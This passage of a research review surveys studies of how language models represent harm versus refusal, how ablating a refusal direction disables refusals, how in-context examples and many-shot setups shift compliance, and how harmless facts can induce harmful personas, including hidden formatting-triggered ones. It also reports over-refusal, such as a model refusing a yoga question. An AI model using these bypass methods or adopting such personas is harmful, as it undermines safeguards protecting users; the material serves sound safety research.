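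The last column is more informative about what the models could do. The question and image stayed the same, and the policy only specified what kind of harm to consider. GPT-5.1 then missed the hazard in 7.7% of cases, so it could usually identify the danger but often didn't unprompted. In another experiment, the researchers gave LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small older model, preference training on safety data. Its failure rate fell by 38.9 points when the malicious intent was explicit, but by only 14.1 points when the danger was hidden. This is more direct evidence that ordinary safety training mainly improves the response to stated harm.

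The benchmark tests hidden consequences, so the model has to predict what would happen if someone followed its answer. It doesn't test harmless demonstrations, where the model has to infer an unstated task. A model could be good at predicting consequences but bad at inferring the task, or the reverse.

### A single direction for refusal

Most of the evidence for the purpose hypothesis comes from studies of models' internals, starting with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). The researchers studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They measured each model's hidden states at the formatting tokens that chat software adds after the user's message, just before the model answers. They then subtracted the average hidden state for 128 harmless instructions from the average for 128 harmful ones. The result is a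 direction, a fixed pattern of change in the hidden state.

This one direction largely controlled refusal. Removing it from the hidden states mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga and warned that the poses could be dangerous.

The direction may represent a judgment that a request is harmful or a decision to refuse it. The models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so either would have produced much the same direction. The yoga answer doesn't settle which it is, because the model may have come to treat yoga as dangerous, or it may have begun a refusal and then produced a reason to match.

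### Judging a request and refusing it

To separate a request's harmfulness from a model's refusal, researchers need requests that the model gets wrong. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), sorted instructions into four groups: harmful and refused, harmless and answered, harmful but answered, and harmless but refused. They examined hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens. The model has processed the full instruction by both points.

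The hidden states of correctly handled requests form two clusters, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. The researchers checked which cluster the requests the model handled wrongly were closer to. At the end of the instruction, these requests grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model went on to answer was close to the other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by behaviour, and the same request was close to the harmless ones that the model answered. The model seems to first represent whether a request is harmful and then, a few tokens later, determine whether to refuse.

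The difference between the harmful and harmless clusters at the end of the instruction gives a harmfulness direction. Adding it to a harmless request made the models refuse, but so did adding the refusal direction. To find out whether the directions did different things, Zhao and colleagues designed an experiment in which a judgment of harm would lead to an agreeable reply:

1. They took a harmless instruction and added a question about whether it could cause harm. The model was to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't.
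2. Without any intervention, the model normally replied "No".
3. When they added the harmfulness direction, the reply tended to change to "Certainly".
4. When they added the refusal direction, the reply generally stayed "No".

The third step is strong evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than make the model produce words of refusal. If that were its only effect, it should have made "No" more likely. Instead, the model produced the opposite word, as we would expect if it now judged the instruction to be harmful.

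The fourth step is less convincing, because "No" is both the correct reply and a typical word of refusal. The refusal direction may have left the model's judgment unchanged, or it may just have pushed the model towards saying "No". A commenter on Zhao and colleagues' online summary raised a related problem, that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional description, and that the direction may work fairly shallowly, by producing refusal words that fit the context.

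They also found that the harmfulness direction varies from one category of risk to another, while the refusal direction is more consistent. If so, a model that detects fraud and violence well may still respond only weakly to an unfamiliar kind of harm. Training a model to accept harmful requests barely changed the harmfulness signal, which suggests that such training mostly affects how the model uses that signal.

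This judgment seems to begin before safety training. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) looked for it in 12 small models from four families, each with a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a version from which other people had removed refusal. A probe trained on only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples could compare a new prompt of each kind and score the harmful one higher about 98% of the time. The results were nearly the same for all three versions, so the information was present without safety training and remained after refusal was removed.

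Safety training may instead strengthen the link between this information and refusal. According to *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, directions from late in pretraining steer the finished chat model only modestly, while directions from any later stage of training steer it much more effectively.

### Do the probes detect purpose?

A probe can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones by relying on differences unrelated to harm. The harmful prompts in one standard collection all end with a full stop, while the harmless instructions that researchers often compare them with usually have no final punctuation. Llorente-Saguer found that a classifier could separate the two sets almost perfectly by checking the punctuation, and so removed it before running the experiments, but subtler differences in style are harder to remove.

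Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that such differences explain much of the apparent success of harm probes. They trained probes on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The probes classified at least 98% of new prompts from the same datasets correctly, but recognised between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts in two other collections. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases did nearly as well on the original datasets.

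In another test, the researchers kept the form of harmful requests but replaced the content, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still labelled 63–92% of these harmless requests as malicious. When GPT-4o paraphrased the same requests, the probes correctly labelled 83–100% of them as harmless. The probes also labelled 40–80% of the harmless requests in XSTest as malicious.

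Llorente-Saguer's probes ranked harmful prompts above XSTest's requests about 98% of the time. Part of the disagreement with Wang and colleagues may come from the measures. A ranking doesn't depend on where the line between harmful and harmless is drawn, whereas Wang and colleagues counted errors at a fixed line, which may be in the wrong place for a new dataset. They also mainly read the last layer, while Llorente-Saguer chose the layer that worked best for each model. These differences probably can't explain the bread result, where the probes seem to have learned the form of the question.

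The criticism applies more to the probes than to the models. A probe learns whatever feature most easily separates its training examples. If that feature is style, the probe can miss a judgment of harm that the model also represents. The experiment with "Certainly" and "No" partly avoids this problem because it measures how an intervention changes the model's own answer to a question about harm.

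But almost all the harmful requests in these studies say what the user wants to do. A model could therefore judge the stated content, represent that judgment separately from its decision to refuse, and still miss an unstated purpose. There is good evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, but much weaker evidence that this representation reflects a request's purpose rather than its explicit content.

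### Recognition without refusal

If a model judges harm in one step and refuses in another, it should sometimes judge a request harmful without refusing it. Li and Harris found many such cases in a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that saves computing time by skipping some layers for some tokens. Skipping layers made the model less safe, raising the rate of harmful answers on one set of harmful requests from 8.3% in the full model to 41.7%.

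The researchers trained a separate probe at each layer to detect harmful requests from the hidden state of the last input token. At layer 16 of 32, the probe ranked a harmful request above a harmless one about 95% of the time. Yet for 62 of 200 harmful requests, the model gave a harmful answer even though the probe at layer 20 had classified the request as harmful.

Next, they kept the request the same and changed whether the model ran or skipped a single later layer. In six cases, skipping a layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer. In one case, running a skipped layer turned a harmful answer into a refusal. Another 170 refusals didn't change, but the seven reversals show that later processing can determine the outcome after the harm is already detectable.

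It also matters when the model runs the skipped layers. Running all the layers while the model read the prompt reduced the rate of harmful answers from 41.7% to 9.6%, whereas running all the layers only while it wrote the answer reduced the rate to 36.4%. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that whether a model refuses is largely determined by the end of the prompt.

Li and Harris also moved a hidden state between two requests, much as researchers do with task vectors. One request asked for a tutorial on repairing security flaws and the other for a tutorial on exploiting them. When they put the state from the harmful request into the harmless one, the model first said that it couldn't provide tutorials, then explained how to repair the flaws anyway. Replacing the state with a random one of the same size had no such effect. This is only one example, but it suggests that at this point the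 model held the tendency to refuse separately from the task.

Most of these results come from one older model with an unusual way of skipping layers. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar separation in ordinary chat models from five families. In Llama 3.1 8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions were most alike in the middle layers and most distinct in the late ones. When harmful requests were disguised, a signal of harm sometimes appeared while the model read the prompt, but the model answered anyway. In other cases the signal was absent during reading, though it could still appear while the model was writing a harmful answer.

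Such late recognition would help with implied harm only if the answer itself looks harmful, which the answer to a harmful analogy may not.

### Two failures with different remedies

A model that helps with a harmful purpose may not have represented the purpose as harmful, or it may have represented it as harmful and still not refused. Llorente-Saguer points out that we can't tell which from the output alone, because the user gets the same answer in both cases.

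Two models that both refuse harmful requests reliably can still differ internally, so a refusal rate is weak evidence of what a model represents when it refuses. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained one model in each pair of Qwen1.5 models on harmful examples, then gave both models the same safety training. Afterward, both almost never complied with harmful requests. The researchers translated the models' hidden states into lists of 20 likely words and counted the words that named harmful goals or methods. The models first trained on harmful examples generally had more of these words, though the largest average difference was only about one extra word in every nine or ten lists. They also became unsafe faster at first when the researchers trained them on harmful examples again.

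If a model doesn't represent a request's purpose as harmful, strengthening its tendency to refuse won't help much, because there is no signal of harm to trigger a refusal. Lowering the threshold would mostly make the model refuse more harmless requests. The model has to get better at working out what a request is for. Training on harmful purposes expressed in mild words might teach it this. Safety policies helped GPT-5.1, which suggests that some models mainly need to be prompted to check the purpose.

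If the model represents the harm but answers anyway, the difficult part, detecting the harm, is already done. Developers can train the model to connect that signal to refusal, as Chua and colleagues do by training the harm and refusal directions to become active together. A monitor that reads the model's hidden states could also use the signal directly. Neither approach would work if the model didn't represent the harm.

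Nobody seems to have tested for either failure inside a model when harmless examples are the only sign of the harmful purpose. The studies by Zhao, Llorente-Saguer, and Li and Harris use single requests. The closest study is probably *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), which covers conversations where the harm develops over several turns and finds that harmfulness remains easier to detect than refusal. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) uses demonstrations, but it measures only whether the model refuses, and its final request states the harm openly.

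A model that carries out a task shown only by examples must have represented the task, but it may still judge only the text of the prompt for harm. The two positions that Zhao and colleagues examined would be good places to test this. If the harmfulness signal at the end of the query grew as harmless demonstrations accumulated, but not when their answers were shuffled, then the model would be judging the task, and any failure to refuse would arise later in its processing. If the signal stayed flat while the model performed the task correctly, the model would have inferred the task without registering that it was harmful.

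## Do ordinary helpful examples make harmful requests more likely to succeed?

Many prompts contain examples of an assistant being helpful, such as a developer's samples of the preferred style or the model's own earlier answers. If these examples lead the model to treat its task as "do whatever the user asks", a series of recipes and history answers could make it less likely to refuse a harmful request that comes next.

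Dai and Patel tested whether ordinary helpful examples make harmful requests more likely to succeed. They distinguish benign compliance demonstrations, in which the assistant helps with a harmless request, from harmful ones, in which it helps with a harmful request. Their queries state the harm openly, so the experiment tests whether examples change a model's response to obviously harmful requests.

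### Three hypotheses

Let Nb be the number of benign examples in a prompt and Nh the number of harmful ones. Dai and Patel compare three accounts of how these numbers affect compliance with a harmful query:

- Under the total-count hypothesis, only Nb + Nh matters. The model learns that the assistant complies, whatever the request. Swapping benign examples for harmful ones should then change nothing.
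- Under the harmful-count hypothesis, only Nh matters. The model already answers harmless requests, so it learns nothing new from seeing more of them answered.
- Under the joint-count hypothesis, both numbers matter, but not equally. Benign examples may increase harmful compliance (amplification) or reduce it (dilution).

Bayes' rule helps to show what each hypothesis would imply about the model. An assistant that refuses harmful requests and one that never refuses would both answer a question about recipes, so the answer hardly favours one over the other. A reasoner comparing only these two assistants should therefore follow the harmful-count hypothesis. Dilution makes sense if the model also treats the requests as evidence. A question about recipes is more typical of an ordinary chat than of a conversation in which someone makes one dangerous request after another, so it makes the ordinary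 Assistant more probable. Amplification would suggest that the model doesn't clearly separate being cooperative from being willing to help with harm.

### Does the kind of example matter?

Dai and Patel tested four models with public weights: Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Gemma-4-31B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They ran 1,404 harmful queries from three safety benchmarks twice, with different random examples each time, which gave 2,808 answers for every mixture. The examples appeared as earlier turns of the conversation. The benign ones came mainly from UltraChat, a collection of general chat requests. A version of GPT-OSS-20B that does not refuse requests wrote the answers in both kinds of example.

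A classifier called WildGuard classified each answer as a refusal or not, and every non-refusal counted as compliance. But *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) points out that WildGuard labels refusal and harm separately, and that a non-refusal isn't necessarily compliance. A vague or useless answer would therefore raise the compliance rate. Without any examples, the rate was 10.3% for GPT-OSS, 15.7% for OLMo, 22.4% for Gemma and 33.8% for Llama.

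To test the total-count hypothesis, the researchers held the total number of examples constant, at values from 4 to 128, and varied the harmful share from 0% to 100%. In Llama, OLMo and Gemma, compliance generally rose with the harmful share, and the differences were statistically significant at every total, so the hypothesis is false for these three models.

GPT-OSS hardly responded to either kind of example. Its differences were significant at four of the six totals with the UltraChat examples, but at none when the benign examples were rewritten versions of the harmful ones. Dai and Patel conclude that all four models distinguish between the two kinds, but for GPT-OSS the evidence is too weak to say so with much confidence.

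One of the rewritten examples changed a request for instructions for building a bomb to one for building a PC and left the rest of the sentence the same. A third set of benign examples came from OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful. With either set, compliance in Llama, OLMo and Gemma still rose with the share of harmful examples, so these models weren't responding only to the topic or the form of the sentence.

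This is evidence against the simplest version of the wording hypothesis, at least for requests in the examples. The OR-Bench requests are a stronger test than the rewrites because their wording is close to that of harmful requests, whereas a model that reacted only to the word "bomb" would also pass the test with the rewrites.

### Adding benign examples

The second test kept the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and added more and more benign ones. Dai and Patel fitted this formula to the results:

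logit P = β0 + β1 log(Nh + 1) + β2 log(Nb + 1)

P is the probability of compliance, and logit P is its log odds. β2 measures the effect of benign examples when the number of harmful ones is held fixed. If β2 is zero, only the harmful examples affect compliance. If it is positive, benign examples make compliance more likely (amplification), and if it is negative, they make it less likely (dilution).

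Increasing the number of benign examples from 0 to 31 multiplies Nb + 1 by 32, so it multiplies the odds of compliance by 32 to the power of β2. The last column of the table lists this factor.

| Model | β2 | Odds of compliance with 31 added benign examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | 0.50 times as high |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | 0.54 times as high |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 (not significant) | 0.96 times as high |
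| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | 1.12 times as high |

Halving the odds lowers a compliance rate from 50% to 33%, or from 20% to 11%. The much smaller increase for GPT-OSS would raise a rate from 10% to about 11%.

Because the formula uses a logarithm, each further example has less effect. The first benign example changes the log odds as much as the sixteenth to the thirty-first combined. This corresponds to the limiting case α = 1 in the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, where the nth example adds evidence in proportion to 1/n. But Dai and Patel chose the logarithmic form in advance, so a good fit for β2 doesn't show that the first example has such a large effect.

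For OLMo, the change in the odds of a harmful request succeeding after 31 benign examples was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 9% lower odds to 1% higher odds, so a large effect in either direction is unlikely under these conditions. For GPT-OSS, the same calculation gives an increase in the odds of between about 3% and 22%.

Dai and Patel suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-OSS to withstand long series of harmful examples but not mixtures, which might explain the slight amplification. It might also have occurred because a modified copy of the model wrote the answers, making their style close to the model's own. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and the effect is small enough that it may not need a special explanation.

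The researchers think ordinary examples reinforce the persona of a helpful and harmless assistant in Gemma and Llama. This is plausible, but the examples also made the conversation longer, and length alone can affect whether a model refuses.

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave agents harmful tasks along with up to 200,000 tokens of padding, most of it random. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, Grok 4 Fast's fell by at least half from about 80%, and GPT-5's stayed high. The padding also made several agents worse at harmless tasks, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the refusals. Dai and Patel limited each example to 2,000 characters but didn't compare benign examples with the same amount of irrelevant text, which would show how much of the dilution comes from what the examples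 convey.

### Prompts with only benign examples

Every prompt used to estimate the β2 values contained at least eight harmful examples. If benign examples work by offsetting harmful ones, they might have no effect on their own. The formula has no term for this interaction, so applying it to prompts without harmful examples would be a guess.

The first test included prompts with only benign examples. In Llama, OLMo and Gemma, compliance generally rose with the share of harmful examples, so compliance on these prompts was at the low end of each model's range. GPT-OSS's compliance was low for every mixture.

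In practice, the important comparison is with a prompt that has no examples. Llama's compliance rate was 10.5 points lower with three benign examples for every harmful one than with no examples. Benign examples alone probably lowered it at least as much, since removing the harmful examples should reduce compliance further. The comparison is less certain for OLMo and Gemma because Dai and Patel's statistical test compares the mixtures with each other, not with a prompt without examples.

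So these four finished models show little sign that ordinary helpful examples alone make openly harmful requests much more likely to succeed. The total-count hypothesis would have been the most alarming to confirm, because it implies that every long, friendly conversation weakens a model's refusals.

### When in training does this change?

Dai and Patel repeated the second test on versions of OLMo from successive stages of training. After SFT, β2 was +0.092, so 31 benign examples raised the odds of harmful compliance by more than a third. It was −0.011 after DPO and −0.012 after reinforcement learning, neither distinguishable from zero. Reinforcement learning lowered compliance overall but didn't noticeably change the effect of benign examples.

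In the version after SFT, general helpfulness thus seems to be tied to willingness to help with harm. SFT treats helpful answers and refusals as good answers to different prompts, whereas the paired answers in DPO can in principle teach the model more directly which kinds of cooperation are unwanted. The result also fits the toy models in which DPO made deeper changes than light SFT to what the models had learned.

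But OLMo's preference data doesn't seem designed to teach the model to tell harmless requests from harmful ones. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), many of the preferred answers came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. Ettinger and colleagues found that a strong contrast between the two answers was critical for the gains from this stage. The data also included 10,000 pairs based on multi-turn conversations, which might have taught the model to treat earlier turns differently, but nobody seems to have tested which part of the data removed the amplification.

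DPO also doesn't seem to have made the OLMo family more cautious in general. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it more than doubled the rate of sycophancy, or agreeing too readily with the user. Latif and colleagues also measured a rise in unsafe answers in that model after DPO, and the same rise appeared in the version trained to reason at length. If the 32-billion-parameter model changed in the same way, it became more agreeable overall while benign examples stopped affecting how it responded to harmful requests. A model's safety and its sensitivity to benign examples would then be separate properties, and a developer would need to measure both.

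All of this evidence comes from one family of models, OLMo, and few developers release intermediate versions of theirs. The amplification disappeared between two particular versions, but each stage of OLMo's training used different data as well as a different method. The experiment therefore doesn't show that preference optimisation would remove the amplification elsewhere, or that SFT with better data couldn't.

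### The order of the examples

Dai and Patel found that the examples closest to the query had the most influence on Llama, OLMo and Gemma, while their order made almost no difference to GPT-OSS. This recency effect is another departure from exact Bayesian inference.

In the prompts used to estimate the β2 values, the researchers normally put the benign examples first, furthest from the query. The dilution in Llama and Gemma therefore can't come from benign examples separating the harmful ones from the query. The same number of benign examples might reduce compliance more if they came last.

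*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) found a similar pattern with a single fixed example of safe behaviour, which protected Llama-3.1-8B best when it came immediately before the model's answer. On two sets of harmless requests, the example made Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B refuse only slightly more often. However, an example chosen to demonstrate safety gives a model stronger evidence that it should behave safely than a recipe does, so this result doesn't show that ordinary helpful examples would protect a model equally well.

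### Copying the format while refusing

A model that refuses may still have learned something from the examples. To test this, Dai and Patel began every example answer with the same words, either the neutral label "Answer:" or a phrase expressing willingness to help. They then checked whether the model's own answers began the same way.

Llama often copied these openings even when it refused. With equal numbers of benign and harmful examples, 86.9% of its refusals began with the neutral label and 51.5% with the willing phrase. OLMo did the same less often. Gemma used the willing phrase in 52.1% of its compliant answers but only 0.1% of its refusals. GPT-OSS mostly gave a standard refusal and ignored the format.

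Llama also copied the neutral label at a nearly constant rate, 86–92% of the time, whether a quarter or three quarters of the examples were harmful. Over the same range, its compliance rose from 10.5 points below the rate without examples to 17 points above it. Llama learned the format about equally well each time, but whether it complied depended on what the examples were about.

Dai and Patel infer that refusal works differently in the two models. In Llama, the decision to refuse seems separate from the format, so a refusal still follows part of the pattern in the prompt. In Gemma, refusal seems to override everything the model learned from the examples.

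The conclusion about Llama is better supported. It fits the evidence from Li and Harris that a model can represent its tendency to refuse separately from the task it is working on. Gemma, however, used the neutral label in at most 3% of its answers but complied with far more than 3% of the requests. It must have omitted the label from most of its compliant answers, so refusal can't be the only reason it ignored the format.

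It isn't clear whether Gemma copied the willing phrase because it was already going to comply, or complied because it had begun with the phrase. Including the phrase in the examples also lowered Gemma's overall compliance by 19 to 23 points but raised Llama's and OLMo's. Dai and Patel suggest that the phrase may have made Gemma suspicious.

A label at the start of an answer is harmless, but a prompt can also teach a role or a way of treating people. If a model kept behaving that way while refusing a request, the refusal would prevent only part of the harm. Llama's behaviour suggests this is possible in principle, although copying one word is very different from adopting a role.

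### Other measurements of harmless context

Three other studies covered related questions with different kinds of requests. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added three harmless questions and answers, on subjects such as geography, to a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). One version of the system prompt described the model as a safe assistant, and another described giving safe answers as the model's task. The final requests were harmful and disguised, so this was a harder test of refusal than Dai and Patel's.

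*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) studied nine commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Jordan asked each model for a negative opinion about a class of real institutions, either directly or after the model had answered a neutral factual question about the same class. Jordan counted an answer as compliance only if two other models both judged it compliant.

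In *SafeLawBench*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models multiple-choice questions about law, with up to five examples. Some models refused to answer, even though the questions weren't harmful requests.

| Study | Harmless material | Final request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and Patel | Chat examples, added to harmful ones | Openly harmful | More refusal in two models, no clear change in one, slightly less in one |
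| Wang and colleagues | Three general questions and answers | Harmful and disguised | Safe answers changed by +0.1 points on average with the role prompt and −6.6 with the task prompt |
| Jordan | One factual question and answer | A negative opinion | Less compliance in all nine models, by 17.8 points on average |
| Cao and colleagues | One to five legal questions and answers | A legal question | Apparently less refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, no change in GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-70B |

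Wang and colleagues report that examples help with the role prompt, but their average excludes a version of Qwen3-8B that reasons before answering. Including it gives the five-model average of +0.1 shown in the table for their main benchmark. Across all four benchmarks, the average change was −0.6 points for the role prompt and −3.0 for the task prompt. Both averages are small compared with the differences between models and benchmarks (standard deviations of 3.1 and 7.6, respectively).

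Wang and colleagues also theorize that examples strengthen a role but distract the model from a task. Yet under the task prompt, the same examples made Qwen3-8B 4.7 points safer and an older Qwen model 21.2 points less safe. A theory based only on the type of system prompt doesn't explain why the examples had opposite effects on these two models.

Jordan's result agrees with dilution and extends it to closed models, which Dai and Patel didn't test. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, gave the opinion 24.7% of the time when asked directly and 0.7% of the time after the factual question. But the opinions were controversial rather than dangerous, and Jordan had picked questions that one of the models sometimes refused. The model may also have inferred from the one factual example that the task was to give facts rather than opinions, in which case its refusals rose for a reason that had little to do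 with safety.

Two of the studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, with opposite results. Examples seem to have made it less likely to refuse ordinary legal questions, but benign examples made it more likely to refuse harmful requests. If the examples had simply taught the model to comply, it should have refused less often in both cases. The legal examples may have made it clear that the legal questions were an ordinary exercise, while the general chat examples gave the model no such reason to answer a harmful query. This is only a guess, because the two experiments differ in many other ways.

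*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports the main conflicting result, that long contexts of harmless questions and answers weakened refusal in Llama models at least as much as harmful ones did. However, the prompts included an instruction designed to undermine refusal. Dai and Patel used no such instruction, which may account for much of the disagreement. Each helpful answer could look like an example of the assistant obeying a hostile instruction if the prompt contains one, but otherwise looks like normal behaviour. An experiment could test this by varying the instruction while keeping the models, examples and length the same.

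Even if dilution were common, we would learn little from it about harmless examples selected for what they have in common. Dai and Patel drew theirs at random from large collections, so the examples share hardly anything except a helpful assistant. The latent task that fits them best is to be the ordinary Assistant, and more evidence for that task should strengthen refusal if it has any effect. Examples that are individually just as harmless, but fit a harmful task or character better than an innocent one, would be evidence against the ordinary Assistant.

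## Can harmless facts lead a model to take on a harmful character?

Unlike a random mixture of recipes and history answers, facts about one person's life can suggest a character other than the ordinary Assistant. A tyrant's birthplace and favourite music may be as harmless as a recipe, but a model that works out from them who he is might also take on his views.

Betley and colleagues found this effect in fine-tuning (*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, 2025). They trained a model on 90 facts about Adolf Hitler, each harmless and not enough by itself to identify him. The model took on his persona, even on subjects that the training data didn't cover. The single assumption that the speaker is Hitler explains all 90 answers, and training seems to favour broad explanations like this over 90 unrelated habits. Sturgeon and colleagues mention a milder example, in which a model trained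 on archaic bird names began to answer like someone living in the 1800s.

Most users can't fine-tune a model, but anyone can put facts in a prompt, and software can put them there by accident.

### Facts in the prompt

Kim, Berczi and Ududec tested this in *You Are What You Read* (2026), with nine personas and thirteen models. They gave each model harmless facts about a persona as ordinary conversation turns, with no examples of harmful behaviour, and then asked about subjects the facts didn't cover. Identity adoption, or how often the model answered as the persona, rose along an S-shaped curve as facts were added and passed 50% within 3 to 10 facts. Models that adopted a harmful persona expressed its characteristic views on unrelated questions up to 80% of the time. Models also fully adopted harmless personas, but gave almost no misaligned answers when they did.

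The harmless figures serve as a control. Facts about them also fill up the context and make the model stop answering as the Assistant. If either of these were enough to undo safety training, the harmless figures would have produced harmful answers too. The harm must therefore come from the particular character. This is close to the pure case of implied harm, since the examples are accurate and individually harmless and the final question is innocent.

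The threshold also gives a rough idea of how much a model learns from each fact. In the earlier calculation, ten facts that each doubled the odds raised them from 1:1,000 to about even. For three facts to be enough, each must multiply the odds by ten. Such a fact is strong evidence about who someone is, but it is still harmless.

Kim and colleagues could also make the persona appear only under certain formatting, so a test without that formatting could miss it.

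Earlier experiments by the same group show how much models differ. The group gave facts about Hitler to Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1, asked each test question in a separate conversation, and had another model score the answers for alignment from 0 to 100. Llama began to identify as Hitler at around six facts, and with 32 facts its alignment score fell to between 20 and 30. GPT-4.1 claimed to be Hitler about 90% of the time, but its score fell only to between 70 and 80. On a broader set of 38 questions, Llama's average fell only from about 91 to 74, partly because many of the questions gave a dictator's views little chance to show.

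Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, used the same kind of facts for a larger set of characters, with 24 harmful ones, both real and fictional, and 20 harmless ones. They asked a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters two questions about who it was, and two more about what it would do as ruler of the world and how it would choose between the lives of 100 strangers and absolute power. The model answered each question three times.

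| Characters | Identity adopted, 32 facts | Alignment score, 32 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 93% | 11 |
| Harmless | 97% | 90 |

Without any facts, the model never claimed to be one of the harmful characters, and its alignment score was 100. The gap between the two rows confirms, with many more characters, the pattern that Kim and colleagues found. The scores for single characters are much less reliable because each comes from only six answers. Rosa Parks's alignment score of 72, for example, is probably noise or a quirk of the judge.

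Hitler is an exception. The model claimed to be him in only half of its answers, but its alignment score was 0. If this isn't also noise, a model can express a character's views without claiming to be that character, and only asking the model who it is would miss some of the harm.

However, the two alignment questions lend themselves to villainous answers. A model that plays Sauron convincingly has to say something terrible about ruling the world. The score of 11 therefore depends partly on how wicked the characters are, and it doesn't show how the model would treat a user who asked for ordinary help.

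### Why the character has to be familiar

Llama 3.3 70B took on characters more slowly when Sturgeon and colleagues tested it. They used ten historical figures and five generic types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. Llama answered five questions about its name, birthplace, era, occupation and the most important person in its life, and a second model judged whether Llama was speaking as the character.

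| Number of facts | Character adopted (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 25.1 |
| 15 | 37.3 |
| 20 | 46.9 |
| 32 | 50.4 |

This average passes 50% only at 32 facts, compared with 3 to 10 in the study by Kim and colleagues. The choice of characters probably explains most of the difference. The model adopted the more famous characters 80–100% of the time and never adopted some obscure ones. When the model adopts some characters after a few facts, others after many and others not at all, the average rises gradually even if the curve for each character is steep.

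If the model is inferring a latent task, a character's fame should matter. A character who appears often in the training text has a higher prior, and the text supplies more facts for the model to match to the prompt. *You Are What You Read* reports limits of this kind from earlier experiments. Lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names didn't produce a persona when placed in the prompt, even with 90 examples, although Betley and colleagues had used such lists successfully in fine-tuning. Harmless facts may therefore fail to evoke a harmful character who rarely appears in the training text, or many more of them may be needed.

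But an unnamed character can also affect a model's internal activity. As described earlier, Sturgeon and colleagues used a truth probe to compare false statements that a character would have believed with ones the character would have rejected. The largest effect came from facts about a generic 1930s radio engineer (1.24, against an average of 0.88), even though he isn't a specific person the model could recognise.

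Sturgeon and colleagues' detailed results show that much of this effect in Llama has little to do with one particular character, although they write that control facts don't reproduce it. Facts about the lives of several other people still produced an effect of 0.67, and encyclopaedia-style facts produced about 0.35. The researchers suggest that biographical facts in general prime the model to favour beliefs people held in the past, and that the specific person adds a little to the effect. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only facts that matched the character had a positive effect (1.18, compared with −0.27 for the mixture of people). The evidence that harmless facts make a model represent one particular character is therefore stronger for Qwen's internal activity than for Llama's.

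### Personas in yes-or-no answers

A human reader could often guess the figure from the biographical facts. In the study by Radmard, nobody could have done so, because the questions were nonsense and the answers were only "yes" or "no". One of them asked whether teaspoons would whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami. The experiment worked as follows:

1. Radmard gave a model one of two personas, an aligned one or one that gave dangerous advice on a single subject, such as medicine, finance or sport.
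2. After the model had answered some questions about safety in that persona, it got the nonsensical questions. Radmard recorded how strongly it leaned towards "yes" or "no" on each.
3. He selected the questions on which the two personas differed most, and paired each with the answer that was relatively more likely under one of them.
4. He put these questions and answers into a new conversation, without the persona or the advice, and tested how the model responded to questions about safety.

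The main control used the same questions in the same order, with only the answers randomized, so any difference must come from the pattern of "yes" and "no". In most cases, answers from the dangerous persona made dangerous advice more likely in the new conversation. In Mistral Small 24B, this held for every subject, and the effect also spread from one subject to another. The effect was less consistent in Llama 3.1 8B, where financial advice hardly changed and only answers collected after medical advice reliably affected all the subjects.

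In Mistral, the effect reversed when Radmard removed the persona prompt before collecting the nonsensical answers but left the dangerous advice in the conversation. The answers then made later advice safer. He suggests that dangerous advice with nothing in the conversation to explain it had put Mistral into a "defensive" persona. In Llama, removing the prompt strengthened one of the effects. So even a researcher who knows that a conversation contained dangerous advice can't assume that answers collected from it will make a model more dangerous.

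Radmard's setup amplifies the effect in two ways. He kept only the most revealing questions, and he compared the probabilities the model assigned to safe and dangerous answers he had generated in advance, rather than counting harmful answers. This comparison can detect a shift too small to change what a user would see. The result therefore doesn't show that the effect is common in ordinary conversations.

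### When the examples show the harm

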